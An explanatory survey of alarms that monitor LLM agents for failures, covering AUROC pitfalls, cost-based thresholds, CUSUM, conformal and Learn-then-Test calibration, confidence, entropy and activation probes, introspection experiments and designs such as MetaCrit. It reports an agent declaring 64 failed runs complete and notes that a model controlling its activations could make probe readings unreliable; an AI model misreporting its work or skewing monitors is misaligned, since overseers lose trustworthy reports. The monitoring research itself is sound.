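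Two monitors with the same AUROC can make very different alarms. Suppose monitor A gives a high score to 40% of failing runs and the same low score to all other runs. A failing run then outscores a sound one 40% of the time and ties with it 60% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Monitor B gives a low score to 40% of sound runs and the same high score to all other runs, so its AUROC is also 0.7. Monitor A can catch 40% of failures with no false alarms, while monitor B can't catch any failures without interrupting 60% of sound runs.

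*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports that one monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 on 1,882 agent runs from another project. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as an alarm firing at random on 5% of runs would have caught.

An AUROC for complete runs can also reflect information that arrives too late for an alarm. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) scored finished runs of an agent that operates a desktop computer. Its combined score had an AUROC of 0.828, and counting how much text the agent had generated gave 0.802, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when both had to work during the run, with a 20% limit on false alarms, CURA's alarm caught 56% of failures and the text count caught 38%.

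### When an alarm is worth raising

The right threshold depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a run is failing, given the evidence so far, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Firing is a mistake if the run is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Staying silent is a mistake if the run is failing, so its expected cost is *pM*. Firing is therefore cheaper when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

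*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a needless interruption costs the support desk $2 and a missed failure costs $38, the alarm should fire whenever the probability of failure exceeds 2/(2 + 38), or 5%. Most warnings near that threshold will be false, but they will still be worth having. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) likewise give false alarms lower priority, because an unnecessary warning in robotics may be only an inconvenience, while a missed one can be catastrophic.

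*M* should include only the loss that the alarm would prevent. If the response rescues only half of the failing runs, *M* falls to $19 and the limit rises to 2/21, or about 10%. *F* also depends on the response, since a second look costs less than stopping the run. Stopping every run when the alarm went off would have cut the share of tasks that Kumar and colleagues' agent fully solved from 80.3% to 72.3%.

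The rule uses the probability of failure, which can be calculated from the warning score and the base rate, the share of all runs that fail. In the support desk's example, a score of 51 is equally common among sound and failing runs, so it doesn't change the odds of failure. Each point above 51 multiplies the odds by about 1.25, and each point below divides them by the same amount. With costs of $2 and $38, the alarm should fire when the odds of failure are better than 1 to 19. If 10% of runs fail, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the best threshold is 47.6. If only 1% fail, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the best threshold is 58.5.

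### Rare failures and long runs

The base rate also determines how many alarms are real. Suppose an alarm monitors 10,000 runs, detecting 71% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate, which is close to what Dubey's monitor achieved on simulated data.

- If 10% of the runs fail, the alarm catches 710 of the 1,000 failures and also fires on 450 of the 9,000 sound runs. About 61% of its alarms are real (710 out of 1,160).
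- If 1% of the runs fail, it catches 71 of the 100 failures and fires on 495 of the 9,900 sound runs. Only about 13% of its alarms are real (71 out of 566).

The detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC are the same in both cases. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that the ROC curve can mislead when one kind of case greatly outnumbers the other. They prefer to plot precision, the share of alarms that are real, against the detection rate.

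By the cost rule, even an alarm that is right 13% of the time is worth acting on if a miss does more than about seven times as much harm as a false alarm. If a miss does less harm than that, the designer needs far fewer false alarms. Restoring precision to 61% when 1% of runs fail would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to below 0.5% without detecting fewer failures.

A low false-alarm rate can also be misleading if it applies to each step instead of each run. Suppose an alarm checks every step and wrongly fires on 1% of sound steps. If the checks are independent, the alarm interrupts about 39% of sound 50-step runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and 87% of sound 200-step runs. In practice, false alarms often cluster in a few unusual runs, which lowers these figures, but a designer can't count on this clustering.

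To interrupt only 5% of sound 50-step runs, the alarm would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step, again assuming independence. Dubey avoids this assumption by recording the highest score in each sound run and setting the threshold so that only 5% of these maximums exceed it. This allows for clustering, but the result still depends on run length. If the agent later takes on tasks four times as long, and each quarter carries an independent 5% risk, the alarm will interrupt about 19% of sound runs (1 − 0.95⁴).

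### Adding up small signs

Some failures consist of many slightly odd steps, none of which would exceed a sensible threshold. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence. Kumar and colleagues and Dubey both use it, and both credit it to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. It takes three steps:

1. Start with *S*(0) = 0.
2. At each step *t*, measure the surprise *x*(*t*) and calculate *S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*).
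3. Fire when *S*(*t*) exceeds *h*.

The constant *k* is an allowance for ordinary surprise, and *h* is the threshold. With *k* = 1 and *h* = 4, a run that gradually goes wrong might look like this:

| Step | Surprise *x* | Calculation | Sum *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0 + 1.2 − 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.2 + 2.5 − 1 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.7 + 2.8 − 1 | 3.5 |
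| 5 | 3.0 | 3.5 + 3.0 − 1 | 5.5 |

The alarm fires at step five, although no single surprise exceeds 4. The allowance should lie between the average surprise of sound steps and that of failing steps, so that the sum keeps returning to zero during sound processing and climbs during a failure. Stopping the sum at zero prevents earlier sound steps from delaying a later alarm. Without this floor, 40 sound steps with an average surprise of 0.5 would lower the sum to −20. If the agent then failed with a surprise of 3 at every step, the alarm would take 13 steps to fire instead of 3.

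CUSUM takes time to accumulate evidence. If surprise stays at 1.5 during a failure, the sum rises by only 0.5 per step and exceeds 4 at the ninth step. If surprise never exceeds 1, the alarm never fires. CUSUM can also miss a brief shock, because a single surprise of 4.5 raises the sum from zero to only 3.5. A plain threshold of 4 would catch that shock, so an agent that can do serious damage in one step needs a single-step check as well.

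Lowering *h* makes the alarm fire sooner in any given run. But when Kumar and colleagues lowered *h* from 42.7 to 5.5, the median warning fell from 42 steps before the end of the run to 19. Detection rose from 28% to 61%, and false alarms rose from 2.4% to 15.9%. The lower threshold probably also caught failures that showed up late or ended quickly, which brought the median down. The average warning time can therefore get shorter as an alarm catches more failures, because it leaves out the failures that the alarm misses.

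No threshold helps much if a run ends before the evidence builds up. Dubey tested the monitor on runs from another project, and 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first error, which helps explain why the monitor caught so few of them.

### Calibrating on successful runs

In practice nobody knows the two bell curves, so a designer has to set the threshold from past runs. Failures are often rare, varied and time-consuming to label, while successful runs are usually plentiful. A one-class monitor therefore learns what normal processing looks like from successful runs alone, and treats large departures from it as warnings.

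The designer should divide the successful runs into a training set for the monitor and a calibration set for choosing the threshold. Using the same runs for both would usually make the threshold too low, because a monitor gives lower anomaly scores to the runs it was trained on than to new ones.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain a simple way to choose the threshold. Given *n* calibration runs and a false-alarm limit of *α*, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, when the runs' scores are sorted from lowest to highest. For 99 runs and a limit of 5%, this is the 95th score. A new sound run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking and sets off the alarm only if it lands in the top five, so its chance of causing a false alarm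 is 5%, whatever the distribution of scores. This *conformal* threshold needs at least 19 runs for a 5% limit, because with fewer, a new sound run would have more than a 5% chance of scoring highest.

However, the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer could have drawn. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out that this may not satisfy someone who has only one set and will use it for many decisions. With 99 calibration runs, about 44% of possible sets give a true false-alarm rate above 5%, and about 9% give one above 8%. A designer who draws one of these sets will have too many false alarms for as long as the threshold stays in place. Errors on different runs also depend on each other when the runs share a calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that a standard test for whether a batch contains any abnormal cases,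 with a nominal error rate of 5%, is wrong about 20.5% of the time when the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size.

Learn-then-Test, a method introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, gives a stronger guarantee. The designer chooses a limit *α* and a small risk *δ*, and the method finds a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is at most *α* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For a limit of 10%, a risk of 5% and 100 successful calibration runs, it works as follows:

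1. Before looking at the calibration runs, list the candidate thresholds from highest to lowest.
2. For the highest, count how many of the 100 runs would set off the alarm. Calculate the probability of so few false alarms if the true rate were 10%.
3. If this probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes. Go on to the next one down.
4. Stop at the first threshold that does not pass, and use the last one that did.

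If the true rate were 10%, the probability of four or fewer false alarms in 100 runs would be 2.4%, and of five or fewer 5.8%. The method therefore accepts a threshold with four false alarms and rejects one with five, even though five in 100 is below the 10% limit. Because of this margin, the alarm misses some failures it would otherwise detect, but the designer can be fairly sure from a single calibration set that the true rate is within the limit.

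Trying many thresholds would normally increase the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The fixed order avoids this, because the method can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Sometimes no threshold passes, and the method certifies none. With 28 calibration runs and a limit of 10%, even a threshold with no false alarms would fail, because a 10% rate would produce that result 5.2% of the time, which is above the 5% allowed.

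Kumar and colleagues set their CUSUM threshold this way. To check the method, they randomly split their 290 successful runs 200 times, each time setting a new threshold and testing it on the held-out runs. The false-alarm rate exceeded the limit in 2.0% to 6.5% of the trials, depending on the limit, which is close to the 5% the method allows.

They also tried an alarm whose guarantee applies at every step, however long the run lasts. The method starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets at each step that the run does not resemble a successful one. On a sound run these bets make no profit on average, so by a theorem Ville published in 1939, the stake has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. An alarm that fires at 10 therefore interrupts at most 10% of sound runs. In their data it interrupted 9.7%. It warned earlier than the CUSUM alarm but caught fewer failures.

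### What the guarantee covers

These methods limit the share of future sound runs that set off the alarm, if those runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. The guarantee holds for a finite number of calibration runs and doesn't require a good monitor, so an alarm can meet it without being useful. Suppose the warning score is a random number between 0 and 1. With a 5% limit on false alarms, a conformal threshold will be near 0.95, and the alarm will fire on only 5% of runs, whether they are sound or failing. Kumar and colleagues say explicitly that their certificate does not guarantee that the alarm will detect failures.

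The limit on false alarms is also an average over all sound runs. Suppose 90% of the support desk's sound runs are routine and never trigger the alarm, while the other 10% are database migrations, half of which do. The overall false-alarm rate is 5%, but an engineer who handles only migrations would get false alarms on half of their sound runs, too many to tolerate. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest calibrating separately for each group, which requires enough successful runs in every group.

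A new model, new tools or a different mix of tasks can violate the assumption that future runs resemble past ones. When Dubey moved a monitor from one language model to another without recalibrating it, the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. Kumar and colleagues saw their false-alarm rate triple when they changed the model that planned the agent's work. If conditions drift slowly, a designer can give recent runs more weight in the calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates show that this limits the error caused by drift, but how much remains depends on how far conditions have moved, which nobody knows exactly.

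The calibration runs must also be true successes. Suppose that five of the 99 runs were unnoticed failures with the five highest scores. The conformal threshold, the 95th-lowest score, would then be the score of a failed run, and the alarm would miss any similar failure that scored no higher. The agent's own report is a poor way to pick successes. Kumar and colleagues' agent declared 331 runs complete, but 64 of them had failed.

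Calibrating on failures instead guarantees a limit on misses. Luo and colleagues do this for warnings to drivers and for a robot that grasps objects. If a designer sets the threshold just below the lowest score among 19 example failures, a new failure of the same kind has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lower than all of them, so the average miss rate is at most 5%. With *N* examples, the lowest limit the method can guarantee is 1/(*N* + 1), as *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes.

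So few examples are enough because the guarantee is again an average. Luo and colleagues point out that catching all 30 dangerous situations in a test doesn't prove that a fixed alarm's miss rate is below 5%. An alarm that misses 5% would pass such a test about 21% of the time. Their guarantee also allows misses to occur together. This matters little to a driver who may face one such emergency in a lifetime, but a company with a large fleet could have several misses at once. The guarantee also requires new failures to resemble the old ones, which is harder to ensure for failures than for successes because an agent can fail in ways nobody has seen before.

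Limiting misses does not limit false alarms, since an alarm that is always on never misses a failure. A designer who wants to limit both may find that no threshold works. With the support desk's score, keeping false alarms to 5% requires a threshold of about 56.5 or higher, while keeping misses to 5% requires a threshold of about 45.5 or lower. More calibration data would make these two estimates more precise but would not close the gap between them.

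## Warning signs inside language models

The methods for setting a threshold assume that a warning score already exists. In an agent built on a language model, a developer can get that score from the model's stated confidence, from the probabilities of its outputs and the disagreement among them, or from its activations, which are the internal numbers it computes to produce each word. Stated confidence requires the least access to the model, and activations require the most.

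### Asking the model

The simplest method is to show the model a question and its answer and ask how likely the answer is to be right, from 0 to 100. The warning score is 100 minus the reply. This works with any model that accepts text, including those available only as online services, and requires one short extra call.

A model's stated confidence can be useful even if it is too high. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* distinguishes between how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, called sensitivity, and how closely confidence matches accuracy. Suppose a model is right half the time and states 95% confidence for every right answer and 90% for every wrong one. It is badly overconfident, but an alarm that fires below 92% would catch every error.

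This only works if the overconfidence stays the same from task to task. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of self-knowledge, asked 16 models to predict their success on tasks that combined two subjects, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning. Every model had an average confidence above 73% and an accuracy below 54%. The predictions were much further off than for single subjects, so a threshold set on single-subject questions would let through too many errors on mixed ones.

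MIRROR also had the models bet 1 to 10 points on their answers, winning the stake if right and losing it if wrong. This rule penalizes overconfidence only in part. A bet of *w* points with a probability *p* of being right gains *w*(2*p* − 1) on average, so the best bet is 10 points whether the model is 51% or 99% sure. Wang acknowledges this weakness and bases the main conclusions on other measurements.

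A model may also base a stated figure on the wrong evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Researchers had found that a model could report its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues then asked for either a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence. The model generally reported a high temperature after the crazy sentence and a low one after the factual sentence, whatever the real setting. It was judging the text, and a different model reading the same text could guess the temperature just as well.

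### Probabilities and disagreement

A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word), and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. A monitor can use these probabilities without asking the model anything. One measure of doubt is entropy:

*H* = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has 0.97 and the other 0.03, it is about 0.19 bits. A monitor can also score the whole answer, but it should average over the tokens instead of multiplying their probabilities. A 20-token answer with a probability of 0.95 at every token has a total probability of only 0.36, so multiplying would make long answers look doubtful.

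These scores take almost no extra computation, but the monitor needs the token probabilities, which only some providers supply. The scores also don't separate uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about the wording. If a model puts nearly all its probability on answers that mean a disk is full, but splits it evenly between "the disk is full" and "storage has run out", the entropy at the first word will be high.

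Measuring disagreement avoids this problem by comparing complete answers. The developer asks the same question several times at a temperature above zero, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates the fraction that fall outside the largest group. If six of ten answers blame the disk and four blame the network, the disagreement is 0.4. This method needs only the model's text, but the model has to generate ten times as much of it, which is a lot for an alarm that is supposed to run all the time.

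Token probabilities may be a better warning sign than a model's stated confidence. Oh (2025), in *Before you ‹think›, monitor*, cites studies in which confidence calculated from these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. But probabilities, disagreement and Botvinick's conflict measure all fail to catch an error that the model makes confidently every time. According to *Metacognition in LLMs*, Simhi and colleagues found such errors, called high-certainty hallucinations, across many models and tasks.

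### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations directly. A typical one takes the activations *φ* from one layer of the model, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability of failure:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*φ* + *b*))

With two activations of 0.8 and 0.3, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of −1, the total is (2 × 0.8) − (1 × 0.3) − 1 = 0.3, and the probability is 0.57. Real probes use thousands of activations. The developer finds the weights from examples labelled as sound or failing.

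The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little work. However, the probe needs access to those activations, so the developer must have made the model or downloaded a copy. A probe also depends heavily on its training examples. If most of the failing examples concern databases, the probe may learn to recognise databases instead of failure. Its weights apply to only one layer of one model, so a new model needs a new probe.

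### Wrong answers and broken reasoning

A signal can predict a wrong answer without showing that the reasoning has broken down. If a customer gives the support desk an outdated server address, the agent may reason soundly and confidently from it to a wrong conclusion. On another ticket, the agent may find the right cause in step two and spend the next thirty steps restating it. A confidence score would probably miss both problems, the second because the answer is right.

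A doubtful answer needs a fact-check or a stronger model, while a loop needs an interrupt and a new plan. *Metacognition in LLMs* lists several ways hallucinations arise, including looping or incorrect reasoning, a final answer that contradicts the reasoning before it, and overconfidence. Of these, only overconfidence is a fault in the confidence signal.

A probe could in principle detect either errors or breakdowns, depending on its labels. If it is trained on right and wrong answers, it predicts errors. Training it to detect breakdowns requires examples of them, which are harder to label because there is no answer key for whether a step of reasoning is making progress.

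### The Cognitive Companion

Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, built a monitor that detects breakdowns by sorting an agent's recent reasoning into four states: on track, looping (repeating itself), drifting (moving away from the task) and stuck (making no progress). They tested two versions, mainly on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model.

The *judge* version uses Gemma to check itself. After every second step, Gemma receives the last three steps in a separate call and returns a status, a one-sentence reason and guidance. Unless the status is "on track", the Companion adds the guidance to the agent's next prompt without mentioning that a monitor wrote it. The judge took about 11% of total running time.

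The *probe* version averages the activations of the last ten tokens at layer 28 of Gemma's 42 layers, which gives 2,560 numbers. It intervenes if the probability of trouble is above 0.55. It does not distinguish between looping, drifting and being stuck. Khan and Khan measured no extra running time.

They started with the judge and a single task, the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), which can lead a model to repeat itself. They measured repetition by dividing the number of different words that two consecutive steps share by the number of different words in the two steps combined. "Restart the database now" and "restart the database again" share three words out of five, so they score 0.6. In one comparison, average repetition fell from 0.37 to 0.18 after a single intervention. The measure is crude, since a model that repeats an idea in new words will score close to zero.

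The main test compared the judge, the probe and no monitor on six tasks, with three runs of six steps for each combination. The results are differences in quality from the runs with no monitor, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*):

| Task | Judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus (is a ship the same after every plank has been replaced?) | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Consciousness | +0.43 | +0.87 |
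| Designing a startup | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Choosing a database | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Designing an algorithm | +0.77 | +0.73 |
| Average | +0.05 | +0.47 |

The probe's average depends mostly on the liar paradox task and falls to +0.16 without it. Three runs are also very few. An effect of 0.82 results when one of the six runs in a comparison scores differently from the other five, so a single run could account for each −0.82 in the table. The judge's effect on repetition also disappeared, with an average of +0.01, although the probe's runs were less repetitive (−0.65).

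Khan and Khan conclude that the Companion helps with open-ended and loop-prone tasks but not with structured ones, such as choosing a database. Their results for individual tasks don't support this. For the two structured tasks, their summary lists the probe's average effect as zero, but the figures in the table average +0.37, close to the +0.44 for the two open-ended tasks.

The quality scores are weak evidence too, because Gemma graded its own work. In several runs the Companion never intervened, yet the output scored at least as well as it did without the Companion. Khan and Khan call this a "presence effect" and suggest that it came from biased grading, chance, or some influence from setting up the Companion. Chance or biased grading seems more likely, since a monitor that only reads should not change the output.

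The probe's detection score is no more reliable. The probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on data it had not trained on, but the whole dataset was 35 steps, ten of them labelled as degraded. That score came from layer 28, the best of four layers tested, and the others scored between 0.72 and 0.78. In the later round of data collection, for the six-task test, only three of 32 steps were degraded, too few to calculate an AUROC. The judge supplied all the labels and nobody checked whether they were right, so the AUROC measures how well the probe predicts the judge's labels.

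With two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, the judge gave no measurable benefit on any of three tasks, though it intervened about once per run. Khan and Khan suggest that models this small may be unable to act on guidance. But the quality measure here depended mainly on the length of the response, so it might have missed an improvement. They describe the project as a feasibility study, which is fair because it shows that a probe can run alongside an agent with almost no overhead, but not yet that the probe can detect broken reasoning.

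### Can a model read its own activations?

A model that could read its own activations might not need a probe, but the evidence that models can describe their own processing is mixed. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly added 36 and 59 using several internal mechanisms, including one for sums near 92. When asked how it had done this, it described steps it had not used.

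Ji-An and colleagues developed a more direct test based on neurofeedback, in which a person watches a measurement of their own brain activity and learns to change it. They gave Llama and Qwen models sentences about moral and immoral behavior, each labeled 0 or 1. The label was 1 if a particular weighted sum of the model's own activations for that sentence was high. The model then had to label a new sentence.

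Accuracy rose with the number of examples. The models did best when the weights captured a meaningful distinction, here between moral and immoral sentences, and fairly well when the weights captured a large share of the variation in the activations. But they did much worse than an ideal observer with full access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity. A probe isn't limited in this way, because its designer can choose any layer and any weights.

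In a second task, the models had to change their activations by writing a sentence that would earn a given label. They succeeded, but Aoki and colleagues object that the task requires no access to the activations. If the sentences labelled 1 are all kind, a model can write another kind sentence. A similar objection may apply to the labelling task, at least where the labels follow an obvious difference between the sentences.

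Aoki and colleagues removed the visible clues. They told each model to output one fixed sentence 50 times and to maximise a score, without explaining that the score came from its activations. Some sessions rewarded activations associated with positive feeling, some rewarded the opposite, and some gave random scores. If a model could control the activations, they should have moved in opposite directions under the opposite rewards. On the sentiment task, the activations drifted upwards in all three conditions. Across four models and three datasets, some differences between conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

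*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) extended this kind of test to ten models. With the sentence fixed, three showed small but significant control over their activations. This is mildly good news for probes, because a model that could easily change its activations could also, deliberately or not, make a probe's readings unreliable. But these experiments tested control, and a model might be able to monitor something it can't control.

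Another method, concept injection, tests monitoring by creating a known disturbance. Researchers add a pattern that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the model's activations and ask whether the model notices an unusual thought. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the right layer and strength. They detected it before it had affected their text, so they could not have inferred it from what they had written. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the false-alarm rate was close to zero.

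A model's answer may also fail to report a signal that is present inside the model. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. By default, the model answered that nothing had been injected. But when the researchers translated the activations of its middle layers into words, they found clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the detection rate in its answers from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms.

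Training can improve detection further. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Rivera and Africa used light additional training to reach 95.5% accuracy on concepts the model had not trained on, with no false alarms. It also reports that Lederman and Mahowald investigated another explanation for concept injection results, that a model might notice only that the text looks unusual in its altered state, without detecting the alteration itself. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another attempt to rule out simple pattern matching, in which altering the model's internal beliefs also changed its reports. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence of monitoring.

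For an alarm, it hardly matters whether the model detects the disturbance itself or its effect on the text. A more serious limitation is that an injected concept is an artificial fault. A model that can notice the concept of capital letters injected into its activations may still not notice that it has misread a log file or has been repeating itself for twenty steps.

### From self-knowledge to action

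MIRROR also tests whether a model's self-knowledge carries over to new tasks and whether it affects what the model does, both of which a useful alarm signal would need. The benchmark first measures each model's accuracy on 5,000 questions in eight subjects. It then gives the model tasks that require one of these subjects without naming it. A model that is bad at arithmetic should be less confident when a task requires arithmetic.

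This happened very little. For each of 11 models, Wang calculated the correlation between accuracy in the hidden subject and confidence on the new task, ignoring its sign. The scores ranged from 0.019 to 0.175, where 1 would be perfect transfer. Because the measure ignores the sign, even unrelated numbers would average about 0.07 with 150 tasks. Four of the models scored no higher than that.

To test action, Wang used tasks with two parts, each from a different subject. The model could answer a part itself, use a tool or pass it on. A *confident failure* was a part in one of the model's weak subjects that it chose to answer and got wrong. The average rate for 16 models depended on the help they received:

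| Condition | Confident failures |
|---|---|
| No information | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores for each subject | 60.5% |
| It also gets instructions on how to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program passes on parts in weak subjects | 14.3% |

Showing the models their weaknesses made no difference. Telling them what to do about them helped somewhat, and taking the decision away from the models helped far more. Cao and colleagues had found a similar gap between confidence and effort, which they also narrowed with a controller outside the model.

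The drop to 14.3% makes the outside program look better than it is, because a part it passes on cannot count as a confident failure. The benefit depends on whether someone else can solve that part. When Wang assumed a helper who was right only about half the time, the share of successes rose from 37.3% to 47.5%. With a helper who was right 80% of the time, the gain was 25 percentage points. The model would have handled nearly 39% of the passed-on parts without failing.

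The program is also not an alarm in the sense used here, because it decides by subject, using scores measured in advance, and doesn't monitor the current attempt. Wang compared it with signals from individual answers, allowing each method to pass on the same share of the work, about 48%. Confident failures fell to 31.7% with stated confidence, 32.3% with disagreement between repeated answers, and zero with the subject rule. The zero follows largely from the definitions, because only weak subjects count and the rule passes on all of them. The other two results are more informative. Measuring disagreement requires several answers to each question, yet it did no better than asking the model how sure it was.

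### Does the monitor need to be separate?

Upreti and colleagues interpret MIRROR's results as monitoring without control and conclude that agents need a separate layer above the main loop. Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025) also argue for separation in *Knowing When to Critique*, on the grounds that when one model writes and checks an answer in the same pass, the check inherits the bias that produced the answer. The opposing view is that modern reasoning models already check their work and backtrack within a single stream of text, so a second process adds overhead but little ability.

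MetaCrit, a system by Hou and colleagues, answers a question using four calls to a language model. The first writes an answer. The second, the monitor, assesses the answer but may not rewrite it. The third criticises the reasoning in light of the monitor's assessment, and the fourth combines all three outputs into a final answer. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, MetaCrit reached 94.1% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 70.4% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 75.3% for MetaCrit without the monitor.

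To test whether criticism should be kept separate from writing the answer, Hou and colleagues added the instruction "Distinguish trick questions if needed" to the prompts of eight other methods. All eight then did worse on TruthfulQA. Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer, fell from 75.9% to 18.2%. Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that mixing the two does harm. But they tested one short instruction on an old model, which doesn't show that a model trained to check itself would fail in the same way.

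MetaCrit also separates monitoring from answering less than the argument seems to require. All four calls can go to the same model, in which case any bias in that model remains. The monitor receives a finished answer instead of producing it, which may help it find faults, but it has the same gaps in knowledge. Separation also does not guarantee a gain. Hou and colleagues tested four other methods with distinct monitoring and control stages, and all four scored below ordinary step-by-step reasoning on TruthfulQA.

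One of the four, Monitor-Generate-Verify, uses the same model to estimate a problem's difficulty, choose a strategy, solve the problem and grade the result. In Oh's own test on 659 school mathematics problems, it solved 75.4%, compared with 68.4% for Self-Refine, but took about 38% longer. On TruthfulQA, Hou and colleagues found that it scored 51.8%, almost 19 points below step-by-step reasoning. Its stages help with arithmetic but may reduce accuracy on questions designed to mislead, like those in TruthfulQA.

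Some evidence also supports the single-stream approach. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition as Reward*, trained models to list the knowledge a problem requires, then write a plan, and look back for missing facts if they get stuck. The training reward adds three scores between 0 and 1: the share of necessary facts the model found, how faithfully it followed its plan, and whether its answer was right. If a model lists three of five necessary facts, recovers a fourth by looking back, scores 0.9 for following its plan, and answers correctly, its reward is 0.8 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.7.

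On ten science and medical benchmarks, this raised the average score of a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters from 64.6% to 67.6%, compared with 65.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues' finished model runs without a separate monitor, but they used one during training. A much larger model graded every practice attempt, and another had supplied the lists of necessary facts. Part of the gain may come from the extra information the monitor supplied.

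A fair test of the dispute would give both designs the same amount of computation, since a model may do better with a monitor only because it gets more processing. None of these experiments does this for a separate monitor and a single reasoning model. MetaCrit costs about $2.00 per 1,000 questions, five times as much as step-by-step reasoning. The method closest in price combines answers from several simulated experts. It costs $1.60 and scores 89.4%, so at similar cost MetaCrit's advantage shrinks from 24 points to five. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that works in a single stream, scored 95.0%, slightly more than MetaCrit, but cost $12.00. That comparison doesn't show which design is better either, because o1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo are very different models.

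*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single models with groups of cooperating models on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving both the same number of reasoning tokens. The single models did as well or better. The paper's explanation is that messages between models can lose information about the original problem but never add any. Monitors that work from short summaries may have the same problem. But the evidence about monitors is indirect, because the groups in the study included planners and debaters, and because a probe uses no reasoning tokens.

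Cao and colleagues built a controller that comes closer to addressing the question, although it did not use the same amount of resources as the methods it beat. The controller was separate from the model but relied on the model's own confidence as its signal. For predicting wrong answers, then, there is better evidence for a separate controller than for a separate monitor.

The argument for a separate monitor is stronger for broken reasoning, though mostly untested. A model that is going in circles has to notice this while working from the same text that keeps leading it back. Oh cites a study in which models that began with a poor approach lost almost 20% of their performance and recovered little of it by checking later. An outside process that compares each step with earlier ones will keep running however badly the model is stuck. To find out whether such a monitor is worth the extra computation,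 researchers would have to compare a monitored model with one that spends the monitor's tokens on its own reasoning, using long tasks where loops are common.

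## Alarms on running software agents and robots

Many failures are easier to recognise in a whole run than in a single answer. Restarting a database once is sensible, but ten restarts in a row suggest a problem. The Cognitive Companion checked for such patterns over a few steps of reasoning. Other recent monitors follow complete runs by software agents and robots. Their developers have measured how many failures they catch, how many runs they interrupt when nothing is wrong and, in some cases, how early they raise the alarm.

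### Learning what a healthy run looks like

Dubey built a one-class monitor trained only on healthy runs. After each step, it receives 43 numbers. Thirty-two summarise the step's text, four describe how improbable the model's tokens were, and seven describe the action, including its type, how long it took, how much output it produced and whether it returned an error. The monitor doesn't need access to the model's activations or calls to a second model.

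The monitor treats text, tokens and actions as three separate channels. In each channel it works as follows:

1. An echo-state network updates its memory of the run. This is a neural network whose internal connections are random and never change. Its state *h* mixes the previous state with the newest input *x*: *h*(*t*) = (1 − *a*)*h*(*t* − 1) + *a* tanh(*Wh*(*t* − 1) + *Vx*(*t*)). The matrices *W* and *V* hold the random connections, and *a* sets how quickly new steps replace old ones in memory.
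2. An output layer predicts the next step's numbers from *h* and *x*. Only this layer needs training, which takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional recurrent network.
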